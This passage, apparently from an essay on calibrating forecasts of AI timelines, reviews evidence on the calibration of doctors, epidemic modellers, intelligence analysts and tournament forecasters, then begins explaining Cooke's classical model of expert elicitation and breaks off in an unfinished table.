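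The real practitioners did something similar. Their median of 50% after a clear X-ray is close to the 57% that Bayes' rule gives from a start of 80%. Morgan and colleagues divided each practitioner's odds after the test by the odds before it, to find the likelihood ratio the practitioner had in effect used. For a clear chest X-ray the median ratio was 0.3, which matches the evidence. For a clear mammogram it was 1.0, so the typical practitioner did not lower the odds after a result that should have cut them by at least three quarters. For a positive exercise test it was 21, when the evidence supports less than 3. The starting probabilities were wrong in every case, even where the revision was right.

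The practitioners also did badly when the researchers supplied the starting probability. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but also gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would produce, on average, one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease is about 2%. The practitioners' median estimate of that chance was 95%.

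Judging written cases differs from practising medicine. Half the respondents were still in training, and many worked in academic hospitals, where disease is more common than in the general population. One respondent said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". Doctors often rightly give antibiotics when an infection is only moderately likely, so an answer of 80% may partly express a decision to treat. The patients were also fictional, so the panel's figures come from published research rather than from the patients' outcomes. Most of these objections don't apply to the clinic study, where doctors also overestimated pneumonia but used base rates better. Written cases may therefore exaggerate doctors' neglect of base rates, but the direction of the error is probably right.

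Later surveys also found overestimates, of very different sizes. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), 414 family physicians in Istanbul gave a median of 10% for breast cancer before any test, where the evidence supported 0.2%. In *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (2023), 133 hospital clinicians put the baseline risk of this pneumonia at 20%, where the evidence supported 16%. The overestimate may be larger for breast cancer because it is much rarer, and a doctor who thinks in steps of 5 or 10 percentage points can't express a probability of 0.2%.

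Feedback can remove such a bias quickly, at least for a while. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan* (2024) describes interviews with 25 intensive-care doctors about a rare pneumonia in patients with weak immune systems. The doctors, including specialists in the disease, overestimated how common it was by 16 points. After the researchers showed them the data, the error fell to 2 points. It is unclear whether the error stayed that low once the doctors went back to work.

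### Confidence on easy and hard cases

Doctors can also judge how likely their own diagnoses are to be right. In an online experiment, 118 American internists diagnosed two easier written cases and two harder ones. They were right 55% of the time on the easier cases and only 6% on the harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 to 6.4. They also asked for fewer additional tests when they felt confident, so overconfidence could have kept them from finding their mistakes.

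In recent studies, clinicians' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (2025), physiotherapists rated their confidence at about 76 out of 100 on an easy case and 62 or 63 on two harder ones. No more than 44% of them chose the same diagnosis on either harder case, so if each case had one correct answer, most of them got it wrong. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a study of detecting melanoma on the face, accuracy varied with the difficulty of the case but not with the doctor's confidence. Differences in average confidence between the trainees in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) accounted for only 3% of the variation in their average accuracy.

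Some doctors give incoherent probabilities. In *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (2022), 50 of 67 obstetricians and 73 of 84 lung specialists gave a sequence of two events a higher probability than one of the events alone, although a sequence can't be more probable than either event in it. On average, the lung specialists' probability for the sequence was 20 percentage points higher than the product of their probabilities for its two parts.

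### How long dying patients will live

The best-known study of survival forecasts is Christakis and Lamont's *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000). In Chicago, they telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to a hospice programme and asked how long each patient had to live. The 343 doctors gave estimates for 468 patients, and the researchers counted an estimate as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted. Only 20% of the estimates were accurate, while 63% were too long and 17% too short.

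People often quote the study's finding that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. That is the average of each patient's ratio of predicted to actual survival, and patients who died within days have a large effect on it. If a doctor predicts 30 days and the patient dies after three, the ratio is 10. The average prediction was 107 days and the average survival was 62, a factor of 1.7. The medians were 77 and 24 days, a factor of about 3.

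Average survival was 62 days but the median was only 24, because a few patients lived much longer than the rest. A doctor who predicted the average for every patient would therefore have been too optimistic about most of them. But the doctors' predictions were too high even compared with the average, so the skew explains only part of their optimism.

Softening bad news for patients accounted for only a small part of the doctors' optimism. Christakis and Lamont had asked each doctor for a best guess, meant for the researchers and not the patient, and for what the doctor would tell a patient who insisted on an answer. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (Alexander and Christakis, 2008) compared the two. The doctors would have told their patients 116 days on average, about 10 days more than they believed, but their private estimates were already 44 days too long. A prognosis told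 to a patient is thus a biased record of what the doctor believes.

Alexander and Christakis suggest that doctors consider it worse to predict too short a life than too long a one. The same reasoning could explain the opposite error in diagnosis, because a missed pneumonia can kill and an unneeded course of antibiotics usually doesn't. Early rain forecasters in Salt Lake City hedged in a similar way. Emotional attachment may also affect survival predictions, since doctors in the Chicago study made more errors the longer they had known the patient. The most experienced quarter of the doctors made fewer errors.

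Optimism is common in other studies but not universal. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) collected 4,511 estimates from 17 studies. The median prediction was too long in thirteen comparisons and too short in five, and errors ranged from 93 days too long to 86 days too short. Predicting broad categories of survival was not much easier. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care* notes that of 20 studies in the same review that used such categories, only two found more than 70% of predictions correct and twelve found fewer than half correct. It also reports no improvement from the oldest studies to the newest.

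### Asking for probabilities of survival

Clinicians look much better when researchers ask them for probabilities. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022), about 431 doctors and 777 nurses in England and Wales estimated the probabilities that 1,833 patients with incurable cancer would be alive after various numbers of days. The table shows the doctors' results, with skill scores calculated from their Brier scores and the share of patients who survived.

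| Days ahead | Average stated probability of survival | Patients who survived | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83.2% | 86.3% | 0.070 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 0.129 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 58.2% | 60.3% | 0.169 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 43.1% | 43.2% | 0.183 | 0.25 |

The doctors were, if anything, slightly too pessimistic. Their forecasts a week ahead had the same skill as the National Weather Service's rain forecasts two days ahead, and their skill fell as they forecast further ahead, as it does for rain. The nurses' forecasts were also close to the truth on average, but their skill was lower at longer range, about 0.18 at 60 days.

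Matching averages show only that there was little directional bias, as with Cleo's rain forecasts. The positive skill scores are better evidence.

The same clinicians seemed optimistic when they had to choose between "days", "weeks" and "months". Their agreed choice was right for 62% of patients, too long for 503 and too short for 194. Asking for probabilities may remove optimism, but part of the difference comes from having to choose a single category. Suppose a doctor gives each of ten patients a 30% chance of dying within two weeks. She should not choose "days" for any of them, since each will probably live longer. If she is perfectly calibrated, about three will still die within two weeks, and each will be counted as an optimistic error. An AI researcher's single most likely year of arrival is similarly hard to score because it omits the probabilities the researcher gave to other years.

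The Chicago data also favour probabilities. Alexander and Christakis found that the doctors were less optimistic when they gave probabilities of survival at several dates than when they gave single estimates for the same patients. Stone and colleagues point out that the British clinicians may have had another advantage, because two thirds of the doctors had known the patient for less than a week.

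Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, obtained well-calibrated forecasts by asking oncologists about groups of patients. For each of 102 patients with incurable cancer, the oncologists estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. For instance, 10% of the patients died before the time that the oncologists expected 90% to reach. These forecasts covered a longer period than the hospice ones, with a median survival of 12 months, and they have the same form as an AI timeline that gives dates for several probabilities. But the oncologists had seen many similar patients, while AI forecasters have no earlier event like the arrival of transformative AI to learn from.

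Predictions that are often wrong about individual patients can still be good enough for planning care for a group. Addington-Hall, MacDonald and Anderson (1990), in *Can the Spitzer Quality of Life Index help to reduce prognostic uncertainty*, found that doctors and nurses were wrong about whether a cancer patient would live another year in about 23% of cases. But the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled, as they expected 41% of patients to die within the year and 38% did. A health authority could have used their judgements to decide how much care for dying patients to provide, but errors can't cancel in this way for someone preparing for a single event.

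### Intensive care and forecasts that change the outcome

Intensive care doctors also estimate survival probabilities fairly well. Winkler and Poses (1993), in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, compared four groups of physicians and found them all reasonably well calibrated. The most experienced group scored best, mainly because of its better resolution.

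Doctors' probabilities can also be checked against those from a statistical model. In SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients, physicians estimated the probability that each patient would survive two months and six months. According to a commentary published on CancerNetwork, the physicians' six-month estimates showed no evident bias in either direction when compared with those from the study's statistical model. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with actual deaths, since the physicians and the model could share an error.

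Intensive-care staff look worse when judged on yes-or-no predictions. At the University of Chicago, researchers asked three doctors and a nurse every day whether each patient would live to leave hospital. PulmCCM's *It's official* reports that 23% of the 433 survivors had at least one prediction of death. However, the researchers collected more than 6,000 predictions on 560 patients, or about eleven per patient. If errors were independent, a mistake in about one prediction in forty would produce the 23%.

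A more basic problem with all these results is that the forecast can affect whether the patient lives. Suppose doctors give 100 patients a 10% chance of survival, although 40 would survive with full treatment. Because of the forecast, the doctors and families withdraw life support from 75 patients, who all die. The other 25 receive full treatment, and 40% of them, or 10 patients, survive. The 10% forecast looks perfectly calibrated, though it was 30 percentage points too low for patients who received full treatment.

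To detect the mistake, researchers would need patients whose treatment did not depend on the forecast. More data of the same kind would not help, because every new group of patients would go through the same process. The Chicago researchers kept the predictions private, but that is not enough, because the doctors who made them also helped decide on treatment. This objection applies less to the hospice studies, because their patients were already beyond cure.

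A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a doctor estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of a heart attack and treats him successfully, the forecast will look too high. A forecast that AI will arrive early could similarly delay its arrival if it led governments to slow development, or hasten it by attracting investment.

### Experts' ranges for COVID-19

An epidemic is harder to forecast than a patient's survival because small errors in the growth rate compound. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the UK in April 2020. Most of the experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians or epidemiologists. For each of four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year, respondents gave a best estimate and a range they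 thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Experts' median | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it | Laypeople whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | about 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | about 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | about 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

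The experts were overconfident, and the laypeople much more so. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did only a little better than the rest, with 10% to 27% of their ranges containing the outcome. The experts also underestimated the size of the epidemic, with medians too low for deaths and infections, but their median for the worldwide death rate was too high.

The survey has some common weaknesses. The researchers recruited the experts through social media and asked for their best estimates first, which tends to narrow people's ranges. Three of the four outcomes are themselves estimates.

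A more serious limit is that all four questions concern one pandemic. If 140 perfectly calibrated experts had the same information and gave the same 75% range, they would all be wrong one time in four. The low percentages in the table are therefore evidence of overconfidence, but much weaker evidence than 140 independent tests would provide. The finding that experts did better than laypeople is more secure, since both groups faced the same pandemic.

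American experts in infectious-disease modelling had also underestimated case numbers a month earlier. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes weekly surveys of such experts that began in February 2020. In mid-March, 18 of them forecast the number of reported US cases. Recchia and colleagues compare these forecasts with the later counts. The group's 80% range for 22 March, less than a week away, was 7,061 to 24,180, but the count was 33,404. For 29 March the range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061.

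Reported cases had quadrupled in the week between those dates, doubling about every 3.4 days. A forecast that assumed doubling every five days would have been too low by a factor of 2.5 after two weeks. Some of the growth came from more testing, but the experts were forecasting reported cases, so they needed to allow for that too.

Experts in the same series of surveys did better on a question that looked further ahead. In early May, their 80% range for US deaths in 2020 was 118,000 to 1.2 million, which contained the eventual total of 379,705. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave a much narrower range of 120,000 to 460,000, which also contained it. The experts' median of 256,000 was closer to the outcome than the Metaculus median of 197,000.

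Statistical models do not consistently beat people at forecasting epidemics. According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025), people tended to forecast COVID-19 cases better than models in two earlier comparisons, but a combination of models forecast deaths better. Restricting the forecasts to those of self-declared experts made no difference. Models may forecast deaths well because deaths follow reported cases by a few weeks, so a formula can use those cases to predict them.

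Epidemic forecasters also sometimes predict too many deaths. For the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37% of published forecasts came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Of seven forecasts presented as best cases, four were still too high. The forecasters may have misjudged the disease, or their warnings may have helped prompt a response that slowed it. We can't tell which from the final number of deaths. Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to judge by stating which public-health measures they assume and giving a separate probability for each plausible policy.

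## Intelligence analysis: forecasts in reports, tests of officials and tournaments

Intelligence analysts forecast what foreign governments and armed groups will do. They don't act on their own forecasts, as doctors do, although the governments that read them may. Researchers have measured calibration in three settings, and the results conflict. Analysts writing reports for the Canadian government were underconfident, national security officials taking a short test were extremely overconfident, and volunteers in a long forecasting tournament were close to calibrated.

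### Forecasts in finished reports

Few intelligence reports contain numbers that a researcher could score. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith of the CIA writes that he tried to count the right and wrong judgements in the main American reports, but "it proved to be impossible."

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) used better material, forecasts from the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes reports for senior officials. In the internal versions of these reports, analysts gave most of their forecasts a probability on a nine-value scale (0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of 10). "Very unlikely" might be a 1 and "almost certain" a 9. The finished reports included only the words. A manager reviewed each forecast and other experts in government usually commented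 on the draft, so the numbers reflect the organisation's judgement more than any one person's.

The reports, written between March 2005 and December 2011, contained 1,943 forecasts with numerical probabilities. Two experts from outside the division decided whether the events had happened. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them. About a fifth of the forecasts had wording too vague or evidence too mixed for a clear verdict, so Mandel and Barnes left them out. They also excluded 48 others, mostly because a team had made them or some data were missing. That left 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts.

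The analysts put 94% of these on the right side of 50%. Their Brier score breaks down as follows:

$$\underbrace{0.016}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{0.182}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{0.240}_{\text{uncertainty}}=0.074$$

This gives a skill score of 0.69, while the best figure for the National Weather Service's rain forecasts was 0.47. The analysts had almost no directional bias, since their average probability was within a percentage point of the base rate. Their fault was underconfidence. The best simple correction would have changed their 75% to 90% and their 25% to 10%, and would have cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. (Mandel and Barnes tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to find it, so it would probably do less well on new ones.)

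The result does not depend much on the forecasts they left out. Counting the unclear outcomes as partly right or half right raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Some other forecasts had no number because the analyst used a word like "could" or "might", and treating those as 50% gave a score of 0.097.

### How easy questions raise the score

A Brier score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecaster. Suppose an analyst scores 0.20 on hard questions and 0.01 on easy ones. If half her questions are easy, her average is 0.105. If four fifths are easy, it is 0.048, so she looks twice as good even though her skill is the same.

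A forecaster can do much better than the base rate just because her questions are easy. If half the events in a set are practically certain to happen and the other half practically certain not to, the base rate is 50%, but anyone who reads a newspaper can get a skill score close to 1. The Canadian analysts largely decided which forecasts went into their reports, and some of those forecasts may have been easy. In one, they judged it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

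To check, Mandel and Barnes had experts rate each forecast as easier or harder. When an event that happened was randomly paired with one that didn't, the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened about 97% of the time for the easier forecasts and 91% for the harder ones, so they had high resolution on both. They were also more underconfident on the harder forecasts. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions, so easy questions probably don't fully explain the underconfidence.

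Mandel and Barnes tested the idea again in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), this time with 3,622 forecasts that the analysts had expressed in words. They translated terms such as "likely" into numbers and again found good calibration, good resolution and some underconfidence. Forecasts made with near certainty (5% or less, or 95% or more) were worse than the others at separating events that happened from events that didn't, though they should have been the best if easy questions had produced the good results. The key judgements in the reports were as accurate as the other forecasts. But they could translate only 2,013 of the forecasts, because the wording of the other 44% was too imprecise. There is also no comparison with well-informed outsiders answering the same questions.

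### American reports

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, studied close to 200 American assessments, made from 1957 to 1966, of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. The intelligence agencies began assessing the problem systematically only in the late 1950s, according to the National Security Archive (2005). Close to 80% of the assessments that Miller could test were correct. They went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures.

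Few countries built nuclear weapons in those years, so an analyst who always said "no" would probably have been right most of the time. The improvement is therefore more interesting than the 80%, although part of it could have come from saying "no" more often. It did not necessarily come from having more information. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, and found that knowing more about a country's intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate.

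The least favourable results come from Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner's study of 99 forecasts in 41 American intelligence reports. The reports were well regarded, and analysts from several agencies had contributed to each. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes the forecasts as overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall.

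These reports gave no numbers, so five other experienced analysts read them and stated the probability that each report implied for a particular event. The readers often disagreed, and their probabilities were 50 or more percentage points apart on 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers. Analysts bet points on the same questions in an internal prediction market, and its administrators decided the outcomes from news reports and other sources.

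Far fewer events happened than the reports seemed to imply. Only 1 of the 29 events with an implied probability between 20% and 40% happened, compared with 2 of the 22 between 40% and 60% and 8 of the 24 between 60% and 80%. This is a directional bias towards overestimating probability, which looks like underconfidence below 50% and overconfidence above it.

Some of the bias may have come from the translation. In an invented example, a report warns that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence. The corresponding question is whether two groups will kill at least 100 of each other's members within a week, before a fixed date, with at least ten deaths on each side. This event is much narrower than the one in the report, and a reader could easily overlook the difference. The readers' own opinions also affected their answers. Each reader gave a personal forecast before reading the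 report, and these forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they then found in the reports.

But the bettors on the prediction market could read the exact wording, and their probabilities were also too high, though less so. Of the 15 events they gave a 60% to 80% chance, only 4 happened. So either the questions were unusually hard or American analysts expect too many events to happen.

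### A test of national security officials

Friedman avoided the translation problem by asking for numbers directly. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials at four institutions of advanced military education, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. The officials came from more than forty of NATO's allies and partners. About three quarters were serving in the military and the rest were civilians. In each survey, they estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

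The officials made 63,130 assessments and were extremely overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true just under 60% of the time, and when they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The Brier score shows what this cost them. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. With 57% of such statements true, the average is

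$$0.57\times0.01+0.43\times0.81=0.354$$

Over all their answers, the officials averaged 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always saying 50%. About 68% of them scored worse than 0.250, and 16% scored worse than 0.335, the average score for random answers.

The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought likely were true much more often than the ones they thought unlikely. But like Cleo in the rain example, they lost the benefit of it through overconfidence. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had moved every answer towards 50%.

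The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they saw was true. Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one version at random. For example, half might be asked for the chances that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half saw the names reversed. Only one version can be true, so the average answers to the two should add up to 100% at most. They added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

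This is a directional bias of about 5 points per statement, and it fits the rest of the data. When officials gave 90%, they were 33 points too high, and when they gave 10%, they were 22 points too low. Overconfidence of about 27 points at both ends, plus an upward bias of 5 or 6 points, would produce those figures. Most of the error is therefore overconfidence, but the wording of a question also matters. A survey that asks for the chance that AI will reach some level by 2040 may get a higher figure than one that asks for the chance that it won't and subtracts the answer from 100%.

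Answering in words instead of numbers made little difference. Officials who used the American intelligence agencies' standard terms were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time, so these officials too were biased towards believing statements.

Friedman also tested a short training exercise. Before starting the survey, a random group of officials spent an average of two minutes reading an explanation that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph of their results. This group scored 0.274 and the others 0.291 (lower is better), and about 91% of the improvement came from giving more cautious answers. Even with the training, they scored worse than someone who always answered 50%. Since each official took only one survey, Friedman could not tell how long the effect would last.

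He notes other limits. Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so the results measure quick intuitions rather than the considered output of an intelligence agency. The answers came from individuals, while governments often rely on the judgement of groups. Most questions concerned current facts, and only 2,546 answers were forecasts. Those were even more overconfident, but the forecasting questions may have been harder.

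### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament and did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after two years.

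The project's forecasters were volunteers, not intelligence analysts. To enter, they needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests and exercises. IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. It wanted events to be resolved within about a year and rejected those that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely, which removed the easiest questions. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and could change their probabilities until a question closed. Their payment did not depend on accuracy, but they received regular Brier scores, and a public ranking showed the leaders.

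*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people over three years. On average, forecasters gave the outcome they thought most likely a probability of 65.4%, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time.

The project randomly assigned its forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive about an hour of training or none. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different estimates, to use statistical models where they could, and to beware of overconfidence. Team members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning, but they did not have to agree on a forecast.

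The Brier scores come from *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) and cover second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month. The paper uses Brier's original scale, so the table halves its figures. The overconfidence figures come from Moore and colleagues and cover all three years.

| Forecasters | Brier score, first week | Brier score, last week | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
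|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.13 | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| In teams, no training | 0.19 | 0.08 | 2.8 |
| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.035 | not in this analysis |

Teams mainly improved accuracy, and training mainly reduced overconfidence. The benefit of one hour of training lasted the whole forecasting year. Self-rated expertise had little relation to accuracy or calibration.

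Some overconfidence remained, mostly when forecasters were certain. Nearly 8% of all forecasts gave an outcome a probability of 100%, and only 84% of those outcomes happened. Mellers and colleagues found that these forecasts were least accurate early on, with about 70% correct in the first fifth of the time a question was open and about 90% in the last fifth.

### Superforecasters and pooled forecasts

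The superforecasters were generalists with a strong record on these questions. After the first year, the project put the five best performers from each of its twelve experimental groups, 60 people or about the top 2%, into five elite teams. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, their scores did not fall back towards the average in either of two successive years. If their first-year results had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen in the second year.

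Part of the superforecasters' success must have been skill, but working in elite teams may also have made them better. The project selected them and changed their working conditions at the same time, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributed. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Frequent revision can't explain their whole advantage, because they were already well ahead in a question's first week. Even so, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes the project's best forecasters as people who regarded forecasting as a skill that needs practice, sustained effort and constant attention to the news. Superforecasters were still slightly overconfident, though better calibrated than the trained teams.

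According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team produced the project's official forecasts by pooling its volunteers' forecasts and then moving the result towards 0% or 100%. The best version of this method gave some forecasters more weight than others and discounted older forecasts.

Moving a pooled forecast towards the extremes makes sense if the forecasters know different things, even when most people are overconfident. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 80%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 4. Someone who had seen both would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is 80%. If both had found the same piece of evidence, 80% would be right.

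In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's success to pooling as well as to talent, training, teams and elite teams. People sometimes confuse these effects. For example, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* first attributed one result to superforecasters, but later corrected the attribution to the project's best pooling method.

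Even these methods could fail on a single question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at around 20%, which was about how often such events happened in a four-month period, and lowered their figures as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, about the same as a constant forecast of 15% would have scored, while untrained people working alone scored a better 0.66. On this question alone, training and teamwork would have seemed to make forecasts worse.

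### Why the results differ

The officials' profession did not cause their overconfidence. Friedman compares the officials with 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online, and with the Good Judgment Project's volunteers.

| Stated probability | True, officials | True, public taking the same survey | True, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

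The officials did about as badly as the public on the same kind of test. The project's volunteers, who were not officials, did much better on different questions under different conditions. They were better educated than most people and exceptionally motivated, which may explain some of the difference, but the conditions probably matter more.

Review by colleagues, one of those conditions, can't explain much. The volunteers who worked alone and without training had nobody to check their forecasts, yet they were overconfident by only 4.3 points. In the project's experiments, working in a team reduced overconfidence by less than 2 points. Several agencies had reviewed the American reports that Stastny and Lehner studied, and the reports' implied probabilities were still far too high.

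Mandel and Barnes favour accountability as an explanation for the Canadian analysts' caution. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and a confident mistake is embarrassing. Mandel and Barnes support this explanation with their finding that the analysts were more underconfident on the subjects that mattered most to policy. Accountability may explain why the Canadians were underconfident rather than overconfident. It doesn't explain the volunteers' good calibration, because their only penalty for a bad forecast was a lower place in a ranking that showed user names.

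Feedback also seems less important here than in weather forecasting. The volunteers received regular scores, but they were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. The Canadian analysts had no systematic feedback.

The difficulty of the questions probably explains part of the gap between the Canadian analysts and the volunteers, because harder questions leave more room for overconfidence. The Canadians were on the right side of 50% for 94% of their forecasts, while the volunteers' favoured outcome happened only 63% of the time. These percentages are not quite comparable, because some of the volunteers' questions had more than two possible outcomes.

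But IARPA deliberately chose hard questions, and its volunteers were still far better calibrated than Friedman's officials. The questions could explain this gap only if Friedman's were even harder, or were misleading. Surprising facts make good quiz questions, and people who reason sensibly from general knowledge will often be confident and wrong about them. Moore and colleagues mention a long-running dispute over whether artificial tasks of this kind exaggerate overconfidence. Friedman found the bias on almost every subset of his questions, so a few trick questions can't explain it, but a general tendency to pick surprising facts could.

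People also do better when they can choose what to forecast. The Canadian analysts could leave a forecast out of a report or word it so vaguely that nobody could score it. The volunteers answered an average of 65 questions each and could skip those they knew nothing about, but Friedman's officials had to give a probability for every statement.

The volunteers and officials differed even more in effort. Most of the volunteers spent several hours a week reading about their questions. The officials' exercise took about twenty minutes, including feedback. That left well under a minute for each statement, so the officials could do little more than give a first impression. They were also instructed not to look up the answers.

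Effort and choice of questions are therefore the best explanations for the officials' extreme overconfidence, because the Canadian analysts and the volunteers benefited from both. This is an inference from studies that differ in many ways. A proper test would give the same people the same questions twice, once with a minute for each and once with a week.

### The closest match to an AI survey

Of these designs, Friedman's test most resembles a one-off survey of AI experts. Survey respondents usually answer alone and in one sitting. The organisers choose the questions, no colleague reviews the answers, and respondents face no penalty for a wrong answer. A panel that answered new questions every few months and saw its scores would be more like the tournament.

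AI researchers know more about their subject than most officials know about, for example, the number of civilians killed by Boko Haram. That knowledge should improve their resolution but may not improve their calibration. Moore and colleagues report that the political experts in Tetlock's earlier study were overconfident by 12 points on average, by more than 20 points on long-term questions in their own field, and by about 3 points on short-term questions outside it.

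The studies imply opposite corrections. If AI experts give a 25% chance of transformative AI by some date, the correction that suited the Canadian analysts would lower it to 10%. Among Friedman's officials, even statements given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, so a correction based on them would raise the 25% to above 30%. The similarity in design favours an upward correction, but not Friedman's exact figures, because they depend on how many of his statements happened to be true.

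## Elicitation that scores experts on questions with known answers

A survey organiser can test her own experts instead of borrowing a correction from another profession. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the target questions, which are the ones the study is meant to answer. The experts who do best on the test get the most weight in the combined answer. The Montserrat committee used this method, and volcanologists still do. *Software-driven structured expert judgment* (Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Kolumbo, a submarine volcano near Greece, that used 20 test questions and 64 target questions.

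### From test answers to weights

For each quantity, the expert gives three figures. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second (her median) and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three figures divide the possible values into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, so they can count how many true values fell in each bin. They then calculate

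$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of test questions, $s_k$ is the share of true values that fell in bin $k$, and $p_k$ is the bin's stated probability. An empty bin adds nothing. $T$ is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, $T$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her score for statistical accuracy, Cooke's measure of calibration, is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least as large by chance. Higher scores are better, unlike with the Brier score.

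With ten test questions, a calibrated expert expects 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values in the four bins. Suppose the actual counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Then

$$T=20\left(0.6\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05}+0.4\ln\frac{0.2}{0.45}\right)=20\,(1.075-0.324)=15.0$$

and a calibrated expert would do this badly only about twice in a thousand tests. The table compares this expert with three others.

| True values in each bin | $T$ | Accuracy score | Pattern |
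|---|---|---|---|
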